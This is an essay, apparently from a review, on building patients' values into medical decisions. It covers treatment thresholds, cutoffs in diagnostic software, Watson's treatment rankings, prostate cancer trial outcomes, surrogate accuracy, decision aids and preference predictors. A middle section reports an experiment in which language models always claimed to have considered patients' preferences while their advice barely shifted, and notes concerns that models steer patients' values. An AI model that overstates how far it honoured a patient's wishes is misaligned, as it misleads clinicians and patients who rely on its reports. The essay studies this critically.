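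Djulbegovic and colleagues also consider patients, such as the pianist, whose diagnosis is certain and who want to prevent a later event. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of that event is above $RV_H \cdot H_{rx}/RRR$. The pianist's drug had a relative risk reduction of 0.3 (from 20% to 14%) and a 0.1 rate of numbness, which she counted as 0.8 times as bad as a recurrence, so her threshold is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.3, or about 27%. If a later scan raised her risk to 30% and the drug still removed three-tenths of it, she should change her mind and take it. The accountant's threshold is about 3%. A doctor who records only that the pianist "declined treatment" won't have the information needed to advise her when her prognosis changes.

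The same threshold can be expressed as a number needed to treat, the number of people who must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues show that the values of clinicians and patients determine the highest number that justifies treatment. The pianist's drug prevents one recurrence for about every 17 people who take it, and she would want it only if that number were 12 or lower.

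Few doctors work this way. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, this is partly because the classic model's thresholds often look implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. People are also influenced by things the formula leaves out, such as how much they would regret a mistake. Hardly anyone can say offhand whether deafness in one ear is two or three times as bad as blindness in one eye. The formula is more useful for showing which facts and values a decision depends on than for producing an exact percentage at the bedside.

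Preferences also affect whether a patient should have a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of the treatment and on the reliability and risks of the test. The range in which testing is worthwhile is narrower for a patient who dreads an invasive test.

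### Cutoffs in diagnostic software

Birch and colleagues argue that a woman's values should affect what is done about her probability of having breast cancer, though not the probability itself. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further investigation, typically a biopsy. Several AI systems instead produce a continuous score for the likelihood of cancer, so somebody has to choose the score that triggers a recall. Lowering this cutoff misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms, and whoever chooses it has to weigh one error against the other. If the programmer sets a single cutoff and the software hides the probabilities, the programmer's weighting of those errors is applied to every woman.

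Published examples of such cutoffs suggest that the values in them are easy to overlook. Birch and colleagues describe software that recommends a recall above a 70% probability of cancer. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, that cutoff is right only if a needless recall does more than twice as much harm as recalling a woman with cancer does good. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the paper, suggests a cutoff of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. She would have to consider avoiding a needless recall at least nine times as important as finding a real cancer, and very few women can hold that view. Both numbers are only illustrations, but a developer who picked a cutoff because it sounded cautious could make the same mistake in a real product.

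Birch and colleagues support two alternatives. In both, the patient first answers a questionnaire about her attitude to risk, like those financial advisers give investors. One item might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than miss a cancer. In the first alternative, the software gives the clinician the raw probability, and the clinician uses the probability and her answers to make a recommendation. In the second, the software combines the two into a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or overturns.

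They reject having software take the patient's values into account without a clinician, arguing that patients do not want this. A Dutch survey of the general population found no support for AI reading mammograms without a radiologist, and most respondents in the group's own survey of American patient-advocacy organisations accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Both surveys predate the spread of language models, and public attitudes may have changed. The surveys also measure trust and don't show whether the clinician's involvement leads to better decisions.

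Birch and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire has its own problems. The wording of a question can sway the answer. A woman who usually hates false alarms may want to be cautious this time, so she needs a way to override her profile. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so they cannot weigh that risk. Some have no preference, and the software still needs a default cutoff for them.

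That default is another value judgement by someone other than the patient, but it is less of an imposition if she can see and change it. A screening programme may also need to restrict personal cutoffs, because biopsy appointments are limited and one woman's low threshold may lengthen another's wait. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends that anyone who sets a threshold for action state how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable. Patients and doctors could then at least dispute those numbers.

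### Ranked lists of treatments

Even without a numerical cutoff, software can also build in values by ranking treatments. Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, criticised Watson for Oncology on these grounds. IBM had developed the system with cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. It drew details such as age, type of cancer and test results from the patient's record and prompted the doctor to check them. It then listed treatments as green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). The order depended on disease-free survival, or how long patients live without the cancer coming back. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid more chemotherapy got the same list as one who wanted to live as long as possible.

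McDougall (2019) argues in *Computer knows best?* that such systems could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decided what was good for their patients. The ranking reflects a general priority that may not be the patient's. Because the list looks like the result of a calculation, doctor and patient may not notice that it involves a value judgement. McDougall argues that discussing the list afterwards is not enough, because the patient would be reacting to an order based on somebody else's priorities when her own should have determined it from the start. She asks for "value-flexible" systems, which would let each patient's goals drive the ranking. She thinks these could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors and patients to talk about what the treatment is for.

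Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, replied in the same journal with *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He objects that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, and that Watson is only machine learning. This does little to weaken her argument, because a list ranked by survival omits the patient's other goals whatever kind of software produced it.

He also argues that machine learning is well suited to personalised medicine, and that a system like Watson could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. He may be right that such a system is possible, but this supports McDougall's demand for value-flexible systems and doesn't defend a product that ranked treatments by survival. The results of *The Value Sensitivity Gap* partly support him, but whether language models can accurately find out a patient's values is a separate question.

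Di Nucci's best objection is that Watson only gives advice. He says patients must take part in the decision but need not help prepare the evidence for it. He adds that human doctors have always put pressure on patients by the way they present options, so it is odd to start worrying when a machine does it.

Advice and decisions are different, but a ranked list of treatments contains a value judgement as well as evidence. Evidence can show that one treatment gives longer disease-free survival and another causes less nerve damage. To colour the first one green, somebody has to decide that survival matters more. Di Nucci later qualified the distinction between advice and decisions in *Ethics of medical AI*, written with Jensen and Tupasela. They accept that Watson supports doctors partly by producing its own answer to their question, and that its possible uses range from a minor influence on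 the doctor to full control over the recommendation. In a busy clinic, the top green item could become the decision without anyone choosing to delegate it.

The published tests of Watson would not have detected this problem. Di Nucci and colleagues describe two early studies that measured how often Watson's suggestions agreed with those of cancer specialists, but even perfect agreement would not show that the treatments suited the patients. Agreement ranged from 76% to over 96% across different cancers, and a case counted as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared under either green or amber. IBM had funded one study and employed some of the other's authors.

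Di Nucci ends by warning that if software mixes the patient's wishes into its calculations, its advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. I would not call any ranking of treatments purely medical, but his concern about opacity is a good one, and McDougall's proposal has to address it.

If surgery ranks first, the patient should be able to tell whether that is because it works better or because of one of her answers. A system could show the probabilities and her weights separately, and let her change a weight and see how the order changes. That would satisfy McDougall too. The part of McDougall's argument that still holds is an objection to any ranking, by a machine or a doctor, whose values the patient can't see or change.

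Values are harder to find in a language model than in Watson, because the language model's developers never write down a ranking rule. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard argues that values enter when people give the model feedback on its answers, and that the model may end up favouring the priorities of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test each system on a library of cases that turn on values and publish the results on a label. A hospital could then learn that a model tends to make the choice most insurers would make rather than the one most patients would. The label would help the hospital choose a product, but an individual patient may still disagree with most patients.

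### Two men with the same prostate cancer

For localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate, the options differ more in their side effects than in how long patients live. The best long-term evidence comes from ProtecT, a British trial. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can indicate cancer. Doctors found localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. One group had surgery to remove the prostate and another had radiotherapy with a short course of hormone treatment. The third had active monitoring, which meant regular PSA tests and the option of treatment later.

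Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported what happened to the men after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the side effects the men described in yearly questionnaires.

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
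| Spread to other parts of the body (median 15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Long-term hormone treatment (median 15 years) | 12.7% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Urinating at least twice a night (year 12) | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Faecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

After 15 years, about 97% of the men in each group had not died of prostate cancer, and deaths from all causes were also similar. The small differences in prostate cancer deaths could easily be due to chance. But only 45 men died of the disease, too few to prove that the treatments prevent death equally well. The estimate for surgery is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 70% in the rate of death from prostate cancer to an increase of nearly 40%. Even the most favourable figure would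 mean only about two fewer deaths per 100 men over 15 years.

Imagine two men of 62 with identical prostate tumours. One has recently remarried, cares a great deal about his sex life, and doesn't mind regular blood tests. The other is a widower who nursed his brother through prostate cancer that had spread to the bones. He has no interest in sex and would lie awake before every PSA result.

For every 100 men who had surgery instead of monitoring, about 5 fewer had their cancer spread elsewhere in the body, but about 12 fewer had firm erections at year 7, and roughly 10 more wore pads. The first man can reasonably decide that the harms outweigh the benefit and choose monitoring. The widower can just as reasonably choose surgery, since one of its main harms doesn't matter to him and he particularly fears the cancer spreading. A third man, who dreads urinary leakage above all, might prefer radiotherapy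 and accept a higher risk of bowel trouble.

By year 12, only 13% to 17% of the men in each group still had firm erections, so part of the benefit of monitoring is several years of better erections before they decline with age. Those years may matter a lot to a man who has just remarried.

A man's symptoms are a poor guide to his preferences. At year 7, the monitoring group had kept the most sexual function, yet 37% of them said that sexual problems had a moderate or severe effect on their quality of life, compared with 30% after radiotherapy. Donovan and colleagues deliberately set no cutoff for a clinically relevant difference, so that patients and clinicians could judge for themselves.

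These figures also understate the side effects of surgery for a man who would otherwise stay on monitoring. By year 7, 46% of the monitoring group had received surgery or radiotherapy, and the table includes their side effects under monitoring. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* grouped men by the treatment they actually received, and included some who had chosen their treatment. After six years, 53% of those still on monitoring reported erectile dysfunction, compared with 85% after surgery and 74% after radiotherapy. This comparison is not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the men at the start.

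Many men left monitoring in the early years without any evidence that their cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think this probably reflected anxiety in the patients or their doctors. If the anxiety was the patient's, it was a drawback of monitoring that he might have done better to consider before he started. If it was the doctor's, the patient may have had an operation he did not want.

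The percentages do not apply directly to a man diagnosed today. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a recent review, notes that the trial began without the MRI scans doctors now use to assess these cancers, and that monitoring relied mainly on PSA. More than a third of the men turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk disease, so the figures may be too pessimistic for someone whose cancer is confirmed as low-risk.

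Better prediction could also make the choice less dependent on preferences. About half of the men whose cancer spread had the lowest grade of tumour at diagnosis, so the methods of the time were poor at identifying who was in danger. Age may also matter. Among men of 65 or over, 5.9% of the monitoring group died of prostate cancer, compared with about 3% in each of the other groups, while younger men did no worse on monitoring. Hamdy and colleagues advise caution about this age difference, which two earlier trials did not find. If a model could reliably predict that the widower's tumour would never spread, he would have little reason to want surgery.

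### How much of medicine is like this?

In their L.A. Times article, Weinstein and Gurel claim that roughly a quarter of American health spending "flows through" decisions in which patients' preferences meaningfully affect outcomes, such as those about low-risk prostate cancer, atrial fibrillation and chronic knee or back pain. They name no source for the figure and don't explain which conditions or costs it includes, so it is best treated as an unverified estimate. The figure may include the full price of an operation even if nine in ten patients would choose it anyway. The amount of spending that would change if doctors always followed informed preferences could therefore be much smaller than a quarter, but Weinstein and Gurel don't estimate it.

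Preferences do not change the choice when one option is better on every outcome the patient cares about, because it is still better however she weighs them. A trial in ovarian cancer comes close to this. Doctors can detect a possible relapse early from a rise in CA-125, a marker in the blood, but *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* reports that starting chemotherapy earlier because of such a rise did not improve overall survival. A patient who cares only about living longer and avoiding side effects therefore has no reason to start early. A patient who could not bear to wait might still want to, so a doctor needs some idea of what a patient cares about before declaring one option better in every way.

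More often, each option has some advantage, but one is so much better overall that no plausible weights would change the choice. In the eye disease example, the two patients had thresholds of 10% and 30%. If the probability of disease were 60%, both should take the drug, and if it were 2%, neither should. Their different values affect the decision only when the probability is between 10% and 30%, so a doctor with little time should ask most carefully about preferences in those cases.

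The same patient can move into that range as her risk changes. People who have had a blood clot in a deep vein or a lung usually take anticoagulants, which prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the risk of another clot without treatment is so high in the first three months, and the drugs reduce it so much, that a rational patient will always accept them unless there is an obvious reason not to, such as active bleeding. After three to six months, the risk of another clot falls substantially. Whether to continue then depends on the patient's own risks of clotting and bleeding, and on how much she fears each.

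## Who finds out better what a patient wants, clinicians or AI systems?

The calculations in the previous section took each patient's values as given. In practice someone has to find them out, and clinicians have a poor record at this. AI systems have a much shorter record, mostly from written cases in which a researcher had already stated what the patient wanted. Working from stated preferences is easier than learning them from a worried person in a short appointment.

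### Hints that doctors miss

Between 2007 and 2009, Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues sent actors posing as patients to medical practices. Moyer (2010) reported that the actors made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee. Each script contained two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about the patient's life.

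In UIC's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control. A doctor who raises the dose is following the protocol, but the plan won't work if the patient has lost her health insurance and can't afford the drug. Weiner's team calls this a contextual error, meaning the doctor overlooked something in the patient's circumstances or behaviour that the right plan depended on.

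In some versions of the scripts, a doctor who followed up on both hints learned nothing that changed the right treatment. In the others, following up revealed a medical complication, a complication in the patient's life, or both.

| What lay behind the hints | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing that changed the treatment | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A complication in the patient's life | 22% |
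| Both | 9% |

The doctors asked questions about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. Asking was usually necessary for a good plan, but some doctors asked, heard the answer and still got the treatment wrong.

The experiment used only four scenarios, and every visit gave the doctor a chance to make a mistake, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary patients receive a bad plan. Lost insurance is also a circumstance that affects whether a treatment will work, not a preference. A doctor who misses a remark about money may well miss one about the patient's fears, but the experiment did not test that.

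*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 4,496 recordings that real patients had made of their appointments with 666 clinicians at six American veterans' medical centres. Trained listeners found 6,860 hints that a patient was struggling, such as missed appointments or medicines that had run out. The clinicians asked about 55% of these hints. More than half of those questions uncovered a relevant circumstance, and patients volunteered another 821, more than a quarter of all the circumstances the clinicians learned about.

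Before the project gave them any feedback, the clinicians took account of 67% of the circumstances that came to light. This rose to 72% after they began receiving regular summaries of recorded visits. These figures are not directly comparable with the 22% from the actors' visits, because they leave out circumstances that stayed hidden, while the 22% counts only visits in which the whole plan was free of error.

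Four to six months later, the original problem had improved in 73% of cases where the plan took the circumstance into account, and in 46% of cases where it did not. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of plan, and circumstances that are easy to accommodate may also be easier to live with, so the plans probably account for only part of the difference.

Weiner and colleagues also explain why these errors rarely show up in medical records. The doctor who never asks about money writes that the patient's diabetes was poorly controlled and that she increased the insulin. Anyone who reads the note later will find it reasonable. A model that works from such notes can't detect the omission either, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn that a higher dose is the normal response.

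### Guesses by doctors and relatives

Doctors also misjudge preferences themselves. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, uses the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's view of what a patient would choose if fully informed. Like a medical diagnosis, it can be wrong. The report cites research on breast cancer in which doctors believed that 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

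These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with the patients' own answers, so they don't show how often doctors are wrong about an individual patient. A doctor who misjudges the average might still listen carefully to each person. Mulley also had a financial interest in the subject, having received royalties from a distributor of tools that help patients choose. But a gap of 64 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and doctors who start from such a mistaken guess need to talk with a patient at length to correct it.

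Clinicians usually don't find out when they have misjudged what a patient wants. Mulley and colleagues describe a 78-year-old woman with heart failure and breast cancer who has a breast removed on her surgeon's advice. She later learns that a friend with the same cancer chose hormone therapy instead, and realises that she would have done so too. Her operation went well and the pathologist confirmed the cancer, so nothing in the hospital's records counts as an error. Similarly, a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Without such feedback, clinicians learn little from experience about judging patients' preferences.

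Even when patients have stated their wishes, those wishes may not reach the people who act on them. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multi-hospital study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time.

When patients are too ill to speak, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, a relative or friend who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviews studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately tried to predict the answers. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time across 16 studies, according to a summary by the medical blog Pallimed in *Accuracy of surrogate decision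 making* (2006). Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives the law would have appointed.

Later evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gathers studies that used questions about life with dementia or other severe mental decline, and reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

Someone who knew nothing about the individual patient could also reach an accuracy of 68%. If 68 of every 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who answered "refuse" for everybody would be just as accurate. Relatives know the patient's history, humour and religion, but this seems to give them surprisingly little advantage.

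It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes in advance helps surrogates much. In one of the dementia studies, surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites other research in which such discussions made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" but not significantly more accurate. Some surrogates may understand the patient well enough and still choose differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that their errors can come from their own attitude to risk. For example, a husband who can't bear to risk his wife's life may choose the cautious option even if she would have taken the risk.

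### Decision aids

A more promising approach is to help patients work out their own preferences with a decision aid, a leaflet, video or computer program that sets out the options and their likely results, and often asks them how much each result matters. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn describe several trials in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012). In a British trial, women with abnormal menstrual bleeding used an aid and then had an interview about their preferences, and the share who had surgery fell from 48% to 38%. In a Toronto trial on stable angina, an aid reduced the share of patients who preferred surgical treatment from 75% to 58%.

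A fall in operations doesn't prove that patients decided better, since a leaflet that dwelt on complications would also put people off. But many patients base their decision on a mistaken belief. In an American study of people about to have a coronary artery widened for stable heart disease, nearly 90% believed that the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, although good evidence showed that it would not. Some of them should change their minds once they learn this.

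The larger reviews measure the quality of decisions more directly. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review of decision aids covered 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. People who used an aid were about 75% more likely than those given usual care to choose an option that fitted their informed values, in the trials that measured this. For surgery, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports a review of 58 trials with 14,981 patients. Decision support improved patients' knowledge, preparation and decision quality, and reduced their uncertainty. Its effects on satisfaction and anxiety were less consistent.

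Most of these aids contain no AI. Their questions are the same for everyone, with no follow-up to an interesting answer. They still help, which shows that part of finding out what a patient wants can be done without a clinician present and without AI.

### What a language model does with a stated preference

*The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, tested how language models use a patient's preferences, not how well they find them out. The physician Sanjay Basu gave four models a description of a patient, added one sentence about what the patient wanted, and looked at how the recommendation changed.

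He used two cases, both based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in 13 versions. One stated no preference. The other 12 each stated one preference, with two opposite preferences for each of six topics: involvement in the decision, length versus quality of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional remedies. Each version was tested on four models, making 104 trials, of which 100 gave a readable answer.

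Each model had to recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). *The Value Sensitivity Gap* turns these ratings into three measures. The first is the value sensitivity index, the size of the change from the version without a preference, as a share of the largest change the scale allows:

$$\text{VSI} = \frac{|A_{\text{preference}} - A_{\text{none}}|}{4}.$$

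If a model rates its advice at 4 when the patient has expressed no preference, and at 3 when she asks for the safest option, its index for that statement is 1/4, or 0.25. The model's score is the average of its indices for all the statements.

The index ignores direction, so a model whose advice became more aggressive after a request for safety would also score 0.25. The directional concordance rate accounts for direction. Basu decided in advance which way eight of the 12 statements should move the advice. For instance, a patient who puts quality of life first should get less aggressive treatment. The rate is the share of those eight statements that moved the advice the right way. The value acknowledgement rate is how often the model reported noting the patient's values.

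| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Value sensitivity index | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.750 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.000 |

Although the models acknowledged the patient's values every time, their advice shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu reports this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift, but his formula gives 13% to 27%.

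He regards the contrast between full acknowledgement and modest change as a form of misalignment, because a model can tell a doctor that it has considered the patient's wishes when its advice has hardly changed. The warning is sensible, but the perfect acknowledgement rate is weak evidence for it. The instructions told every model to take stated preferences into account and then report whether it had, so a "no" would have meant reporting a failure to follow instructions.

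A small shift can be right, because preferences change the best choice only within a certain range of risk, as the previous section showed. If the patient with chest discomfort needed an urgent test however he felt about side effects, the right shift would be zero. Basu had no panel of doctors or patients to decide how far each recommendation should have moved, so the index measures how much a model responded but not whether that was too little or too much.

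The scale also limits how far ratings can shift. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point but up by three. This may be why Claude and Gemini, which both started at 2, shifted their ratings much more for a patient who wanted to live as long as possible than for one who put quality of life first. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 started higher and showed the opposite pattern. Gemini's low concordance also calls for caution. On the three of eight statements it missed, its rating stayed the same rather than moving in the wrong direction.

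Basu then tried six changes to the instructions on GPT-5.2, with the heart case only. Two of them each raised concordance from 0.500 to 0.625, or one more statement out of eight. One asked the model to score each treatment against several criteria, and the other asked it to state its own leanings before and after it read the patient's preferences. In the loss of responsiveness mentioned earlier, when the model had to list the patient's values first, the index fell from 0.167 to 0.146, a net change of one point on one of the 12 answers. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they are too small to guide anyone writing instructions for a hospital's system.

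The advice usually changed in the right direction, and it changed more in some models than in others. Basu ran each version only once, in February 2026. He plans a larger study of 20 to 30 cases, in which clinicians will judge the answers. Until then, the ranking of the four models doesn't mean much.

### The values a model starts with

When a patient doesn't state her preferences, the model's recommendation has to reflect some other values. In the heart case, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice at 4, while Claude rated its own at 2. Two patients with identical symptoms could therefore receive quite different advice if their hospitals use different models.

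*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces such defaults to the choice of training text and to the human feedback discussed in the previous section. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own, so their preferences influenced how it answered other people.

A user can change the model's values again with a one-sentence instruction. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is fairly short but has no known disease, and whose doctor is considering growth hormone. They gave GPT-4 the same facts about the boy each time and asked it to consider the case as the treating doctor, as the insurer and as the parents. It recommended treatment as the doctor but, Harvard Magazine reports, gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay as the insurer.

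Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, also tested whether models prioritise patients as a doctor would. He took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should come first, and gave the same choices to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. All three agreed with him on straightforward pairs, but much less often when both patients were acutely ill. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted its earlier answers. When Kohane supplied examples of his decisions, GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with him more, while Claude became less consistent and agreed with him less. The study tested models from 2024 and compared them with a single doctor, which is a doubtful standard for choices on which doctors disagree.

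That disagreement can be wide. The RAISE symposium, the group behind the value labels described in the previous section, discussed a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who refuses food supplements. Asked whether to feed her through a tube against her will, 47% of clinicians stressed her autonomy and 53% stressed the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also divided, and a hospital buying one of them could not have predicted from its medical accuracy which side it would take.

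The proposed value label would indicate, at least roughly, whether an AI system leans towards intervention or restraint, and whether it puts autonomy or the prevention of harm first. The label would also separate values about the individual patient from values about money and the use of resources.

Basu's experiment was meant to supply data for such labels, and its results show how detailed they might have to be. GPT-5.2's default rating was a full point higher in the heart case than in the cancer case, so a single score for each model could mislead. The experiment used only one case for each specialty, however, so the difference may come from the patients and not the specialties. If one sentence of instructions can turn a doctor's adviser into an insurer's, as in the growth hormone example, a label for GPT-4 itself is little guide to the product that a hospital has built from it. Testers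 would need to examine the finished system with the hospital's instructions in place, and repeat the test whenever the system or the instructions changed.

### Better treatment plans, but for whom?

In randomised trials, AI has improved doctors' decisions about treatment, which researchers call management reasoning to distinguish it from diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases based on real patients. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 on its own did about as well as the doctors who used it. In the later o1 experiments described above, the model's lead on management cases was far larger.

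Experts wrote the marking scheme for these cases, and the doctors had no patient to question. High marks therefore show that GPT-4 helps doctors think of the right considerations and avoid poor plans, which is useful to every patient, but they can't show that a plan suited a particular patient. For the two men with identical prostate tumours in the previous section, a marking scheme with one correct treatment would penalise a doctor who had listened to the man whose preferences differed from the examiners'.

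Researchers could test this in a trial by writing each case in two versions, with the same disease but opposite patient preferences, and revealing the preferences only to doctors or models that ask. The score would then depend on whether they asked and whether they used the answer. This design would combine Weiner's hidden hints with Basu's paired statements.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

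A patient in a coma can't answer questions, and relatives are often wrong about what she would say. Some researchers have therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. In the original proposal, researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would accept in various states of illness, then fit the model to how the answers vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics. Doctors would enter the patient's details and receive an estimate, such as an 80% chance that she would refuse a ventilator.

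*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) made an early case for using survey data to predict what such patients would want. American law has long let people record their wishes in advance, but many never do. The idea is also more plausible because relatives predict those wishes with low accuracy. If a stranger who always gives the majority answer can match a spouse, a model that also accounts for which groups differ from the majority might do better than both.

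Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors could then ask it what she would have said. This might capture something no survey could, for example that she had nursed her mother through a long illness and written to a friend that she never wanted to go through the same thing.

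The main objection concerns autonomy. Suppose a survey shows that 80% of women like the patient would refuse the ventilator, and she would in fact refuse it too. Critics say that doctors who withhold it because of the survey still fail to respect her autonomy, because they treat her as a member of a group and act on other people's reasons instead of her own.

Defenders of preference predictors can reply that the patient cannot exercise her autonomy at the moment, so the choice is between better and worse guesses about what she would want. Her husband is guessing too, and his guess may reflect his own fears. Patients may also want doctors to use a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that earlier research found strong support for the idea among patients. If a woman has said that she would trust a well-tested model over her brother, doctors who consult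 it are following her wishes.

This reply works well when the alternative is a guess, but not when the patient has said what she wants. If she told her doctor last month that she wanted every possible treatment, statistics about other women are no reason to doubt her. The personalised version partly meets this objection because it draws on her own words, but a grieving family could take a fluent paragraph in her style as a message from her, although it is only a prediction. People also write things in public that they wouldn't say to a doctor, and an email from ten years ago may describe someone with different priorities.

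Relatives mostly support the use of predictors. In interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for an incapacitated patient, 21 were in favour. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what they thought best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought that the surrogate should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the models would be biased against minorities.

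There is still little evidence on how accurately AI systems can identify what patients want. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict patients' values. Technical results were promising, but most applications were theoretical or early prototypes, with little testing on new groups of patients. To be worth using, a predictor would have to be more accurate than both the patient's relatives and a simple guess that the patient wants what most patients want, when all three are tested on the same patients.

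Most of the data on relatives, and probably most of the data for predictors, come from people asked to imagine being ill. Mulley and his co-authors argue that data on preferences must come from people who are actually sick, and they doubt the value of hypothetical answers. A healthy person of 50 who says she would rather die than live in a wheelchair may think otherwise at 70, when she is in one. A predictor that reproduced her first answer perfectly could then be wrong about what she wants at 70.

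### Preferences that form during the conversation

Bundorf and Polyakova pointed out that a patient may not have a preference yet, though predictors, surveys and preference diagnoses all rely on her having one. A woman diagnosed yesterday may never have wondered how many months of nausea she would accept for a 5% better chance of survival. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* describes what a patient first says she wants as an opinion based on what she knows at that moment.

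Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn therefore divide the conversation into stages. The doctor first explains that there is a choice, which depends on what matters to the patient. Then they go through the options, and the doctor watches how the patient reacts to each benefit and harm. The doctor waits until then to ask whether she is ready to decide or would like a recommendation. If her choice doesn't fit what she has said about her priorities, the doctor points this out and they keep talking. The conversation partly shapes her preference.

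Formal methods have the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues describe the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between living in poor health for certain and taking a treatment that would either restore full health or kill her. The interviewer changes the odds until she can't choose between the two options. If this happens at a 90% chance of full health, her present state counts as 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Yu and colleagues warn that answers depend on framing and context. A patient may accept a gamble when told that 90 in 100 patients survive but refuse the same gamble when told that 10 in 100 die.

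Whoever leads the conversation can therefore influence the patient's preference as well as record it. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies" while the patients' values are still forming. Doctors can steer patients too, and Mulley and his colleagues note that they tend to think the right treatment is the one they specialise in or the one their hospital provides most often. A patient who sees a surgeon and then a radiotherapist will probably notice that each favours their own treatment, but if both clinics use the same language model, its bias will look like agreement between the two clinics.

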